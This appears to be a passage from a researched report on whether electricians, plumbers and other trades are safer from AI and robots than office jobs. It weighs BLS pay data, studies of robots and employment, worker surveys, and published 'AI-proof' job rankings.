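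BLS advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the changes instead of the exact values. On that basis, electricians will probably do better than most occupations. The difference between 9% for electricians and 7% for plumbers means very little, and a building slump could erase either gain.

### Hiring and pay so far

Electricians' median pay in May 2025 was $63,190, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. The top tenth of electricians earned more than $108,510, but six-figure pay is far from typical.

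Pay has not taken off, though. BLS's figures for two successive years give these medians:

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | +1.3% |
| Heating and air-conditioning mechanics | $59,810 | $61,010 | +2.0% |
| Construction labourers and helpers | $46,050 | $46,680 | +1.4% |
| All construction trades | $56,490 | $58,150 | +2.9% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

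Consumer prices rose by about 2.4% over the same year, so the median electrician's pay bought slightly less at the end of it. This is surprising during a data-centre boom, but the survey has limits. It leaves out overtime and the self-employed, and BLS didn't design it for comparing one year with the next. An influx of low-paid apprentices would also pull the median down even if nobody's pay fell.

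Industry sources report bigger gains than the official figures show. *Trade Career Outlook 2030*, on a website that promotes trade schools, cites a March 2026 analysis by the recruitment company Randstad, which found that demand for skilled trades was growing three times as fast as demand for professional roles and that data-centre workers were getting raises of 25–30%. Both this and the official figures could be true. If 5% of electricians moved to data-centre jobs and got 30% more, average pay would rise by only 1.5%, and the median might hardly move.

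Construction as a whole gained a net 91,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2025, then lost a net 41,000 in the second and 55,000 in the third. These BLS figures subtract the jobs cut by shrinking and closing firms from those added by growing and new firms. Electricians can be in short supply on data-centre sites while house builders lay off workers.

Employers still report a shortage of skilled workers. HBI's *Construction Labor Market Report Fall 2025* (2025) estimates what the shortage costs by adding the cost of longer building times to the value of the homes that higher costs prevent from being built. HBI is the home-building industry's training body, so it has an interest in recruiting trainees. A real shortage would normally push pay up faster than average, and the May 2025 figures don't show that for electricians.

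Many people who start training also leave it. Fore reports that fewer than half of apprentices finish.

The clearest damage to young workers so far is in office jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

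That is a good reason to worry about a first job in programming or customer service, but it doesn't show that young tradespeople are thriving, because one group can decline relative to another while both struggle. In 2025, unemployment was still higher among people aged 22 to 27 without a degree than among those with one, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

### What earlier robots did to workers

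Anthropic's study of robots covers the longest period, the past 50 years. Over that time, wages and employment declined more in jobs rated as more exposed to robots than in other jobs.

This is consistent with robots displacing workers but doesn't prove that they did. The index rates what robots can do today, and factory jobs score high on it. Factory workers also lost jobs over those decades to imports, plant relocations and the decline of unions. Nursing and general repair may have avoided all three.

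Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, use a design that deals with much of this problem. They compare commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, instead of comparing occupations. Industries adopted robots at very different speeds, so a zone's exposure depends on which industries it started with. In simplified form:

exposure of a zone = Σ (industry's share of local jobs) × (robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

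Suppose carmakers add ten robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any. A zone with 20% of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 2, and a zone with 1% has an exposure of 0.1. If employment and pay then fall in the first zone relative to the second, robots are a likely cause.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduces the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If 60% of people work, there are about 1,670 people for every 1,000 workers, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points is roughly three jobs lost per robot. At today's median pay, the 0.42% wage reduction is about $210 a year.

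The zones most exposed to robots after 1990 had not been doing worse before then, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline for some other reason. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo also separate the effect of robots from the effects of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other computer equipment. Their estimates there ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and from 0.25% to 0.5% for wages, so the published estimate is near the bottom of the range for employment and well inside it for wages.

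Massenkoff and McCrory note that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions. The studies probably disagree partly because some count more of the gains elsewhere, such as lower car prices for customers.

The estimate of three jobs lost per robot is based mostly on factory robot arms that follow a script, so it is a poor guide to how a machine that prints layout lines or ties rebar would affect jobs. It is more useful as a warning about effects on the local economy. A plumber in a car town can lose work when the plant automates, because families there have less money for new bathrooms.

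Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured exposure to new technology over almost two centuries and found that twentieth-century progress consistently raised demand for better-educated, better-paid occupations. Their model of AI predicts that demand will instead shift towards occupations that require less education. That would help the trades, provided robots continue to lag behind software.

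### Office workers who retrain

BLS expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035. If some of the people who would have held those jobs become electricians instead, they will compete with existing electricians.

A rough estimate of the effect on pay needs one number, the labour-demand elasticity, which is the percentage change in the amount of labour employers want when pay rises by 1%.

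change in pay ≈ change in number of workers ÷ elasticity

If the number of electricians rose by 5% and the elasticity of labor demand were −1, pay would have to fall by about 5%, or about $3,200 a year at the median, before employers would hire everyone. The 5% is an assumption, but it amounts to only about 41,000 people, or one for every 18 office jobs that BLS expects to disappear.

The estimate depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows precisely for electricians. At −0.5, pay would fall by about 10%, and at −2 by about 2.5%. The estimate also assumes that no existing electricians leave. If half a percent of them left for every 1% fall in pay, pay would fall by 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3%. If work on the grid and data centres raised demand by 5% at the same time, pay wouldn't fall.

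Training and licensing slow the movement of workers into the trades. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year, and most states require a licence. Someone who lost an office job this month and found an apprenticeship in January would qualify in 2031 at the earliest. BLS notes that some states and localities also require plumbers to have two to five years' experience before working alone.

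Helpers and labourers, who need no licence and already earn the least, would probably feel the pressure first. O\*NET lists slower-than-average growth for the helpers of plumbers and electricians, and a decline for bricklayers' helpers. Many displaced office workers may never enter a trade. Smith points out that the typical blue-collar worker isn't in the trades and is more likely to be delivering parcels for about $40,000 a year.

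Slow entry into a trade is risky for those who enter. People choose an apprenticeship when pay looks good and finish it several years later, at the same time as many others. If construction has slowed by then, new electricians enter the job market during a slump.

### Customers with less money

Tradespeople sell much of their work to people with office jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds that AI adoption reduced real wage growth by 6.7% in exposed occupations without a significant effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that firms adjusted hiring rather than pay. In both cases, some households have less to spend on tradespeople.

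In an invented example, a contractor gets 40% of her revenue from households with exposed office jobs. Their incomes fall by 5%, and they cut spending on building work by 1.5% for each 1% of lost income. Her revenue falls by 0.40 × 5% × 1.5, or 3%. The loss would be greater for someone who fits kitchens and smaller for someone who repairs boilers, since a family can put off a new kitchen more easily than a boiler repair.

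AI may also make the economy much richer. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports scenarios from Anthropic in which US output in January 2030 is $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion, depending on how strong AI's effect is, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. But *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (Open Magazine, 2026) notes that faster automation could leave knowledge workers with flat wages or no job while more of the income goes to owners of capital.

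One combination in the same report, which the newsletter The State of AI found in a footnote, raises output by 7.2% while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what output would be without AI. In a world like that, tradespeople would probably do less work on ordinary people's houses and more on data centres and the homes of the rich. The newsletter notes that continued data-centre building keeps wages up in one of the scenarios. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they make the trades' good fortune look more dependent on one kind of customer than the popular advice suggests.

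### Less trained people doing skilled work

An AI tool that watches the work and gives instructions could let a helper do some of what an electrician does now. Satellite navigation did something similar to taxi driving, where the need to know the streets used to keep newcomers out.

The trades have a lot of close supervision that such a tool might replace. In a 2025 BLS survey, 58.4% of electricians had a supervisor in the immediate work area and 13.4% supervised others. If guidance from a headset let one experienced electrician oversee six people instead of two, a firm would need fewer experienced electricians for the same work. Beginners might gain because they could do better-paid tasks sooner.

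Many states limit how many apprentices a licensed electrician may supervise, so the law would have to change before electricians there could supervise more. Licensing restricts this way that jobs and pay could change more than it restricts most others, and it gives existing electricians a reason to lobby against changing the rules. Unlicensed work such as painting and basic carpentry has less protection.

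Householders could use the same tools on their own homes. Smith, who coaches people through DIY projects, finds them extraordinarily afraid of electrocution, falls, and breaking something permanently by mistake. A chat model can explain how to replace a tap, but the householder is still responsible if a leak damages the ceiling below. Most people will probably keep calling a plumber for any job that could cause a flood.

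Lower prices bring in more customers, which counteracts job losses. If software saves 7% of the labour on each job, labour makes up 60% of the price, and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by about 4%. The firm then needs about 7.5% more jobs to keep all its electricians busy, so each 1% off the price has to bring in roughly 1.8% more jobs. Demand is unlikely to rise that much for emergency repairs, which people buy only when something breaks. It is more likely to do so for rewiring, car chargers and extra sockets, which people put off because of the cost.

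Fore reports that Linda Hubbard, chief executive of the workwear company Carhartt, told a Fortune conference in November 2026 that demand from data centres and infrastructure will grow faster than productivity. She may be right about the next few years, but she has a commercial interest in encouraging people to enter the trades, because Carhartt sells them work clothes.

### Injuries, career length and lifetime pay

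Tradespeople often advise against the trades. When Smith was an apprentice, older workers badgered him to quit and go back to school, in what the apprentices called the "look at these hands" lecture.

Their case starts with injuries. Surgeons rebuilt one of Smith's heels from four fragments and bone from his hip, and doctors weren't sure at first whether he would be permanently disabled. He writes that almost every tradesperson knows someone who has missed a long stretch of work because of an injury.

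The risk varies widely by trade. BLS counted about 52 deaths per 100,000 full-time roofers in 2023, compared with 3.5 for all workers. At that rate, about one roofer in 65 would die at work over a 30-year career. Electricians who wire new offices face much smaller risks than roofers or linesmen, though BLS lists shocks, falls and burns among electricians' common injuries.

Wear on the body can also shorten a career. An electrician who has to stop at 55 instead of 65 loses about $630,000 in pay at today's median, unless she moves into estimating, inspection or running a firm. It is harder to establish how often this happens. About a quarter of skilled trades workers are over 55, according to Fore, which is close to the share in the whole US workforce. Many tradespeople therefore keep working past 55, but this figure leaves out those who have already had to stop.

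Smith also makes a financial case for college. Research that separates the effect of a degree from the kind of person who gets one finds that graduating often adds hundreds of thousands of dollars over a career. He also says that trades pay hasn't risen quickly, apart from a brief period around the pandemic when most of the gains went to a few specialities. The May 2025 pay figures are consistent with this. College is also cheaper than its reputation suggests. After grants, in-state students at public universities paid on average less than $2,500 in tuition and fees in 2024.

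That price leaves out rent and lost wages. A fair comparison has to include the $160,000 that an apprentice earning $40,000 a year would make in the four years a student spends on a degree. Both routes pay off mainly for people who finish them. Smith calls completing the degree critical to the jump in earnings, and an apprentice who drops out after two years usually has no licence.

The weak point in Smith's case is that it rests on graduates who started work before AI could do much of what junior office staff do. If the 16% fall among young workers in exposed occupations spreads or lasts, the return on some degrees will shrink. The return on an apprenticeship could shrink too if enough people respond by choosing trades. An 18-year-old choosing today has good evidence of what degrees have been worth in the past, but the advantage of a trade is mostly a forecast. Which trade she picks may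 also matter as much as whether she chooses a trade or a degree.

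## Comparing what people believe with what the measures show

Young people choosing between a trade and a degree act on what they believe about AI, as do the parents and teachers who advise them. Several large surveys from 2025 and 2026 show what workers and the public expect. Few include questions about particular trades, and their results can seem to conflict because their questions cover different threats.

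### How safe workers feel

The payroll company ADP runs a yearly survey that separates manual from office work. In summer 2025, ADP asked more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets whether their job was "safe from elimination". Only 22% strongly agreed (Hayes and Northup, *Job insecurity*, 2026). The share was 30% among knowledge workers, 18% among skilled task workers and 16% among people who do repetitive tasks. In Australia, the shares were 35%, 20% and 19% respectively (ADP, 2026).

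In *Only one in five workers feel like their jobs are safe* (Burleigh, 2026), 39% of workers in finance and insurance strongly agreed that their jobs were safe, compared with 16% in transport and warehousing, 15% in construction and 12% in manufacturing.

So manual workers feel less safe than office workers, the opposite of what popular advice suggests. But ADP asked about losing the job for any reason, not about AI. Construction workers expect to be looking for work whenever a project ends, and US construction was losing jobs when ADP ran the survey. Seniority matters too, as 35% of executives and upper managers felt safe, compared with 18% of people who don't manage anyone.

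The levels also range from 5% in Japan to 38% in Nigeria, and some of that variation probably reflects how readily people in each country tick "strongly agree". Comparisons between types of work within one country are more reliable.

### What they expect AI to do

When the question is about AI, office workers worry more. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,146 US workers, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, of losing their job within two years to generative AI, which the survey defined as AI that creates text, images, audio or video.

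The average answer was 20%. It was 21% in occupations with high scores on Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and 16% in those with low scores. Workers who use AI on the job averaged 25%, compared with 18% for those who don't. Among the non-users, 53% put the chance below 5%, so most of the group's average comes from the other 47%, who must have averaged between 33% and 38%.

These answers look too high. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%, close to the actual rate of 16%. A yearly risk of 13% is about 24% over two years, so a 20% risk from AI alone would leave almost no room for recessions, closures and dismissals. Hartley and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job postings in the more exposed occupations. But it is too early to judge the workers' predictions fully. Until March 2026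 the researchers asked only people who used AI at work, so for everyone else the two years run until 2028.

Other surveys support the link between exposure and worry. In interviews with Claude users, Anthropic found that people in the most exposed quarter of occupations mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. In a survey of Americans, it found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more worried about job loss than people who had not gone beyond high school.

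Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026). The question covers all jobs, so we can't tell from it whether young people see the trades as an exception.

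In 2024, Pew found that a third of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer truck drivers, compared with 62% of AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about jobs overall. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 39% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. Experts seem to think machines can do the job of driving, while most other people don't.

### How much of their own work

Two Anthropic surveys from 2026 ask people about their own tasks, which is closer to what the exposure scores measure.

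In August, Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5% of US workers think AI will be able to do four-fifths or more of their current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives sample sizes of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, with average answers of 28% and 75% of working time, respectively.

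Some of this gap must come from the difference in jobs, since a carpenter who answers 10% and a programmer who answers 80% could both be right about their own jobs. Physical tasks make up 46% of US working hours by Anthropic's count. If software did about half of the other 54% by 2030 and none of the physical tasks, the national figure would be close to 28%.

The job mix can't explain all of the difference between the two groups, because they also disagree about AI itself. Among staff, 91% expect it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

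The second survey is Anthropic's Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026 and covers about 9,700 regular Claude users. Respondents estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, choosing from five bands that ranged from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic calls the result reported exposure and compares it with observed exposure and with theoretical exposure, the share of tasks a model could do in principle.

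Across occupations, reported exposure rises and falls with both measures, and its level lies between them. So Claude users seem to know roughly how exposed their own kind of work is. They report more exposure than the usage records show. Anthropic says this is partly because the sample consists of heavy AI users and partly because no worker does every task listed for their occupation.

Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for the following year. The expected rise was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure, so construction managers expected roughly as much progress as software engineers. But the survey under-represents construction and transport workers, and it excludes tradespeople who don't use Claude.

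### Trade-school enrolment

If people believed the popular advice strongly enough to act on it, more of them would be training for a trade. Enrolment at US community colleges with a vocational focus did rise by 16% in 2023, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects college enrolment records. That was the highest level since its count began in 2018. But many of those students were probably resuming plans that the pandemic had interrupted, and ChatGPT was less than a year old when the autumn term started. These colleges also teach many subjects besides the building trades.

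Reporters describe the boom as continuing. Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, follows Nizier Lawrence, who left a private college after three years to train as an electrician in Manhattan. He says he wanted a break and was homesick for New York. One student's reasons prove little, but they illustrate why enrolment is a poor measure of what people think about AI. People also choose trades because of college costs, pay, and the wish to live at home.

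School counselors have changed their opinions of the trades more than the advice they give students. Fore cites a 2026 report by the Alliance for America's Skilled Trades in which 95% of school counselors called trade school a credible option, but only 54% said they often recommend it and 28% said they often recommend an apprenticeship.

### Beliefs beside the scores

A belief and a score are comparable only if they concern the same job, technology, outcome and period. Suppose a warehouse packer tells a pollster that AI won't take her job. If she is thinking of chatbots over the next year, the language-model scores support her belief. If she means any machine over the next ten years, the relevant figure is Anthropic's estimate that robots can do 97% of packing work, sometimes for less than a worker's pay. But that estimate measures only exposure, so it doesn't settle whether she'll lose her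 job.

The table compares eight occupations. None of its surveys covers individual occupations, so the second column uses ADP's worldwide figure for each occupation's sector, which includes managers and office staff. Plain numbers in the last two columns are Sartor and colleagues' averages for each occupation's job family, on a scale where 0 is the average occupation.

| Job | Sector's workers who strongly agree their job is safe | Language-model exposure | Robot exposure |
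|---|---|---|---|
| Repair plumber | 15% | Minimal | High by abilities (+1.12), but low by tasks if the work resembles general repair |
| Excavator operator | 15% | Low (−1.33) | Among the top twenty of 774 occupations by abilities |
| Truck driver | 16% | Low (−0.73) | High by both abilities and tasks |
| Warehouse packer | 16% | Low (−0.73) | Robots can do 97% of the work |
| Factory welder | 12% | Low (−0.80) | High by abilities (+0.98), but costly for the whole job |
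| Nurse | 35% | Middling (+0.12) | Middling by abilities (+0.06), low by tasks |
| Software developer | 32% | Very high (+1.45) | Low (−1.11) |
| Insurance clerk | 39% | High (+0.69) | Low (−0.69) |

The measures support the popular advice about plumbers and language models, but not about drivers, packers and equipment operators, whose work is as physical as a plumber's but much easier for a machine to do. Someone who trains to drive an excavator because "jobs with your hands are safe" is choosing one of the occupations most exposed to robots on the ability score, and excavators without operators have started work on real sites this year.

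Workers' own confidence follows a different pattern and is lowest in the sectors with the most robot exposure. Workers there may expect robots to replace them, especially in warehouses. But these sectors also pay less and lay people off more readily, and ADP's question can't separate those explanations.

### Why the two differ

Since 2022, most people's direct experience of AI has been with chatbots, and they seem to generalise from it. Hartley and colleagues found that people who used AI for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job 3.2 points higher, even compared with similar people in the same broad occupational group. Users worried more if they used AI for programming or equipment maintenance than if they used it for writing. Truck drivers get little of this experience because a chatbot can't drive a truck. They then mistake safety from chatbots for safety from AI, although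 a different kind of AI system threatens their jobs.

"The trades" also covers very different jobs, and "construction" covers an even wider mix. Hartley and colleagues list construction among the industries with the highest use of generative AI at work, but manual occupations are among those that use it least. Presumably estimators and office staff account for most of construction's use. A poll of "construction workers" can therefore combine answers from estimators with good reason to watch language models, excavator operators with good reason to watch robots, and repair plumbers with little reason for now to worry about either.

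Third, workers know things about their jobs that the databases omit. O\*NET leaves out touch, and it doesn't record the conditions at individual jobs, such as a seized stop valve or a customer's dog in the kitchen. When Anthropic asked Claude users which tasks AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowing the context. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of tasks AI can do now about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

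### Whose judgement to trust

Workers are a more reliable source than exposure scores on what their jobs involve. An electrician knows whether she spends four or fifteen hours a week on paperwork, and that difference changes her exposure more than the choice of index does. Some published estimates already use this kind of knowledge. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, based its 2025 estimates of automation risk on O\*NET's surveys of how automated jobs are. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026) reports that 20% of US employment is in jobs that are at least half automated, and that 60.4% has at least one nontechnical barrier to displacement.

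Experience helps less in judging what machines will be able to do. People know their job as they do it now, but an employer can change the job to automate it. A plumber may be right that no robot could join pipes behind a bathroom wall, and still lose the work to a factory that delivers finished bathrooms. On drivers, the experts' measures look more accurate than the public's view, because Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver. Long-distance trucking differs from taxi work, but only a third of people expect fewer drivers over 20 years, and that share is low.

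Anthropic's staff can probably predict progress in software better than the public can, because they use new models early and know what is in development. But they have a financial interest in the company's success, and their work doesn't make them good judges of plumbing. For physical jobs, a roboticist's results on an unfamiliar site are better evidence than either group's opinion.

Exposure scores don't predict employment well, and the workers in Hartley and colleagues' survey expect more AI layoffs than anyone has yet measured. But workers estimated their total risk of losing a job fairly well in 2024, so their unease is some evidence of a real problem, even if they are wrong to blame AI.

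### The Planera ranking

Rankings in the news give many people their idea of which jobs are safe. One of the most widely repeated in 2026 came from Planera, a company that sells scheduling software to construction firms. Planera ranked more than 55 manual occupations and left out office, computer and technology jobs. Metal and plastic patternmakers, who make the patterns for casting moulds, ranked as most at risk, at 99%, while cashiers were at 88%. Innovative Human Capital's *The Jobs AI Can't Replace* reproduces the safe end of the list, with electricians at 14%, plumbers at 21% and carpenters at 25%.

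CFOtech US's *Production, service roles face highest automation risk* (2026) lists four inputs: automation risk, employment in 2024, projected change in employment, and median pay. The last three are standard government statistics. The headline percentages come from the automation risk figures, and the news reports don't explain where Planera got them.

Planera's figures may come from the website Will Robots Take My Job, though this is a guess based on resemblance. The site shows both a calculated risk and a poll of visitors for each occupation. Planera's text uses similar risk labels, and at one point it mentions "polling" about social workers without naming a poll. The site calculates its risk figures with a method similar to Frey and Osborne's. *Patternmakers, Metal and Plastic*, a page on what looks like a copy of the site, gives patternmakers 71%, not Planera's 99%, and had nine visitor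 votes. The scores change from time to time, so Planera may have used an older version or another source.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Innovative Human Capital's *Jobs Most Vulnerable to Automation* (2026) reproduces a text that describes the ten riskiest occupations as ones that "will be fully automated in the near future". The companion list of safe jobs says that automation can replace 13% of police officers' duties, and describes emergency medical technicians, at 7%, as the least likely to lose their jobs to machines. The same column of numbers is therefore used for the certainty of full automation, a share of tasks and the chance of losing a job.

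The 99% figure can't be the share of patternmaker jobs expected to disappear by 2034. Planera itself reports 1,570 patternmakers employed in 2024 and a projected fall of 24.4% by 2034, which would leave about 1,190. A 99% fall would leave only about 16.

Employment of milling machine setters is projected to fall 14.4% over the decade, or about 1.5% a year. Employers could reach that without layoffs by not replacing everybody who retires or leaves. Planera's text also mistakenly says that 14.4% of setters "risk losing their jobs", and *Vulnerable Trades*, an article on a manufacturing news site, repeated the claim word for word.

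News outlets added mistakes of their own:

- ITWeb credited the report with finding that white-collar jobs face the greatest threat, though Planera had excluded them.
- The Interview Guys' *A New Study Says Cashiers Face 88% Automation Risk* put telemarketers and data entry clerks on the same list, and those are also office jobs.
- The Manila Times' *Automation risks rise across industries as physical AI adoption accelerates* (2026) called Planera a workforce analytics and automation research firm, which makes the ranking sound more authoritative than a software vendor's publicity.

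Planera's customers are builders, so it has a reason to publish good news about building trades. But its broad contrast between repetitive factory work and varied site work fits the evidence from real robots, and it ranks electricians, plumbers and carpenters in the same order as Frey and Osborne did in 2013. The exact percentages are unreliable, since Frey and Osborne gave carpenters 72%, nearly three times Planera's figure.

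### Other lists of "AI-proof" jobs

Scores for the same job can differ widely between lists. AI Job Watch's *Patternmakers, Metal and Plastic* has a risk score of 76 out of 100, MEO Advisors' *Patternmakers, Metal and Plastic* has an "AI impact" score of 54, and Collab365 has an exposure score of 15 for patternmakers. The gap would make sense if the low score mainly counts what software can do and the high score includes factory machines, but a patternmaker who looks up only one score won't learn that they may measure different things.

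Some rankings of jobs by automation risk reuse other sources' scores. Digital Journal describes one by the agency Eskimoz that combines risk scores from industry assessments with how much a job involves the public. Any error in the reused scores carries over to the new ranking, which then seems to confirm the original assessments.

Some people treat a lack of recorded AI use as evidence that a job is safe. Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that 30% of workers have zero coverage is based on what people used one company's software, Claude, for. The Interview Guys' *These Are the 30% of Jobs AI Can't Reach in 2026* (2026) describes these as jobs AI can't reach, with "a long runway of job security" for the workers. But Claude's records wouldn't show work done by other systems, such as self-driving trucks.

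Lists of jobs safe from automation seldom mention pay either. The Fletcher School at Tufts University counts 38% of American workers as AI-proof in its index of where AI may displace workers, but it calls this group the "near-poverty zone" because so many of its jobs pay badly. The group includes dishwashers, orderlies and roofers, though roofers earn more than the other two and are far more likely to die at work. Electricians earn more than most workers on such lists, which is another reason not to judge "the trades" or "physical jobs" as a single group.
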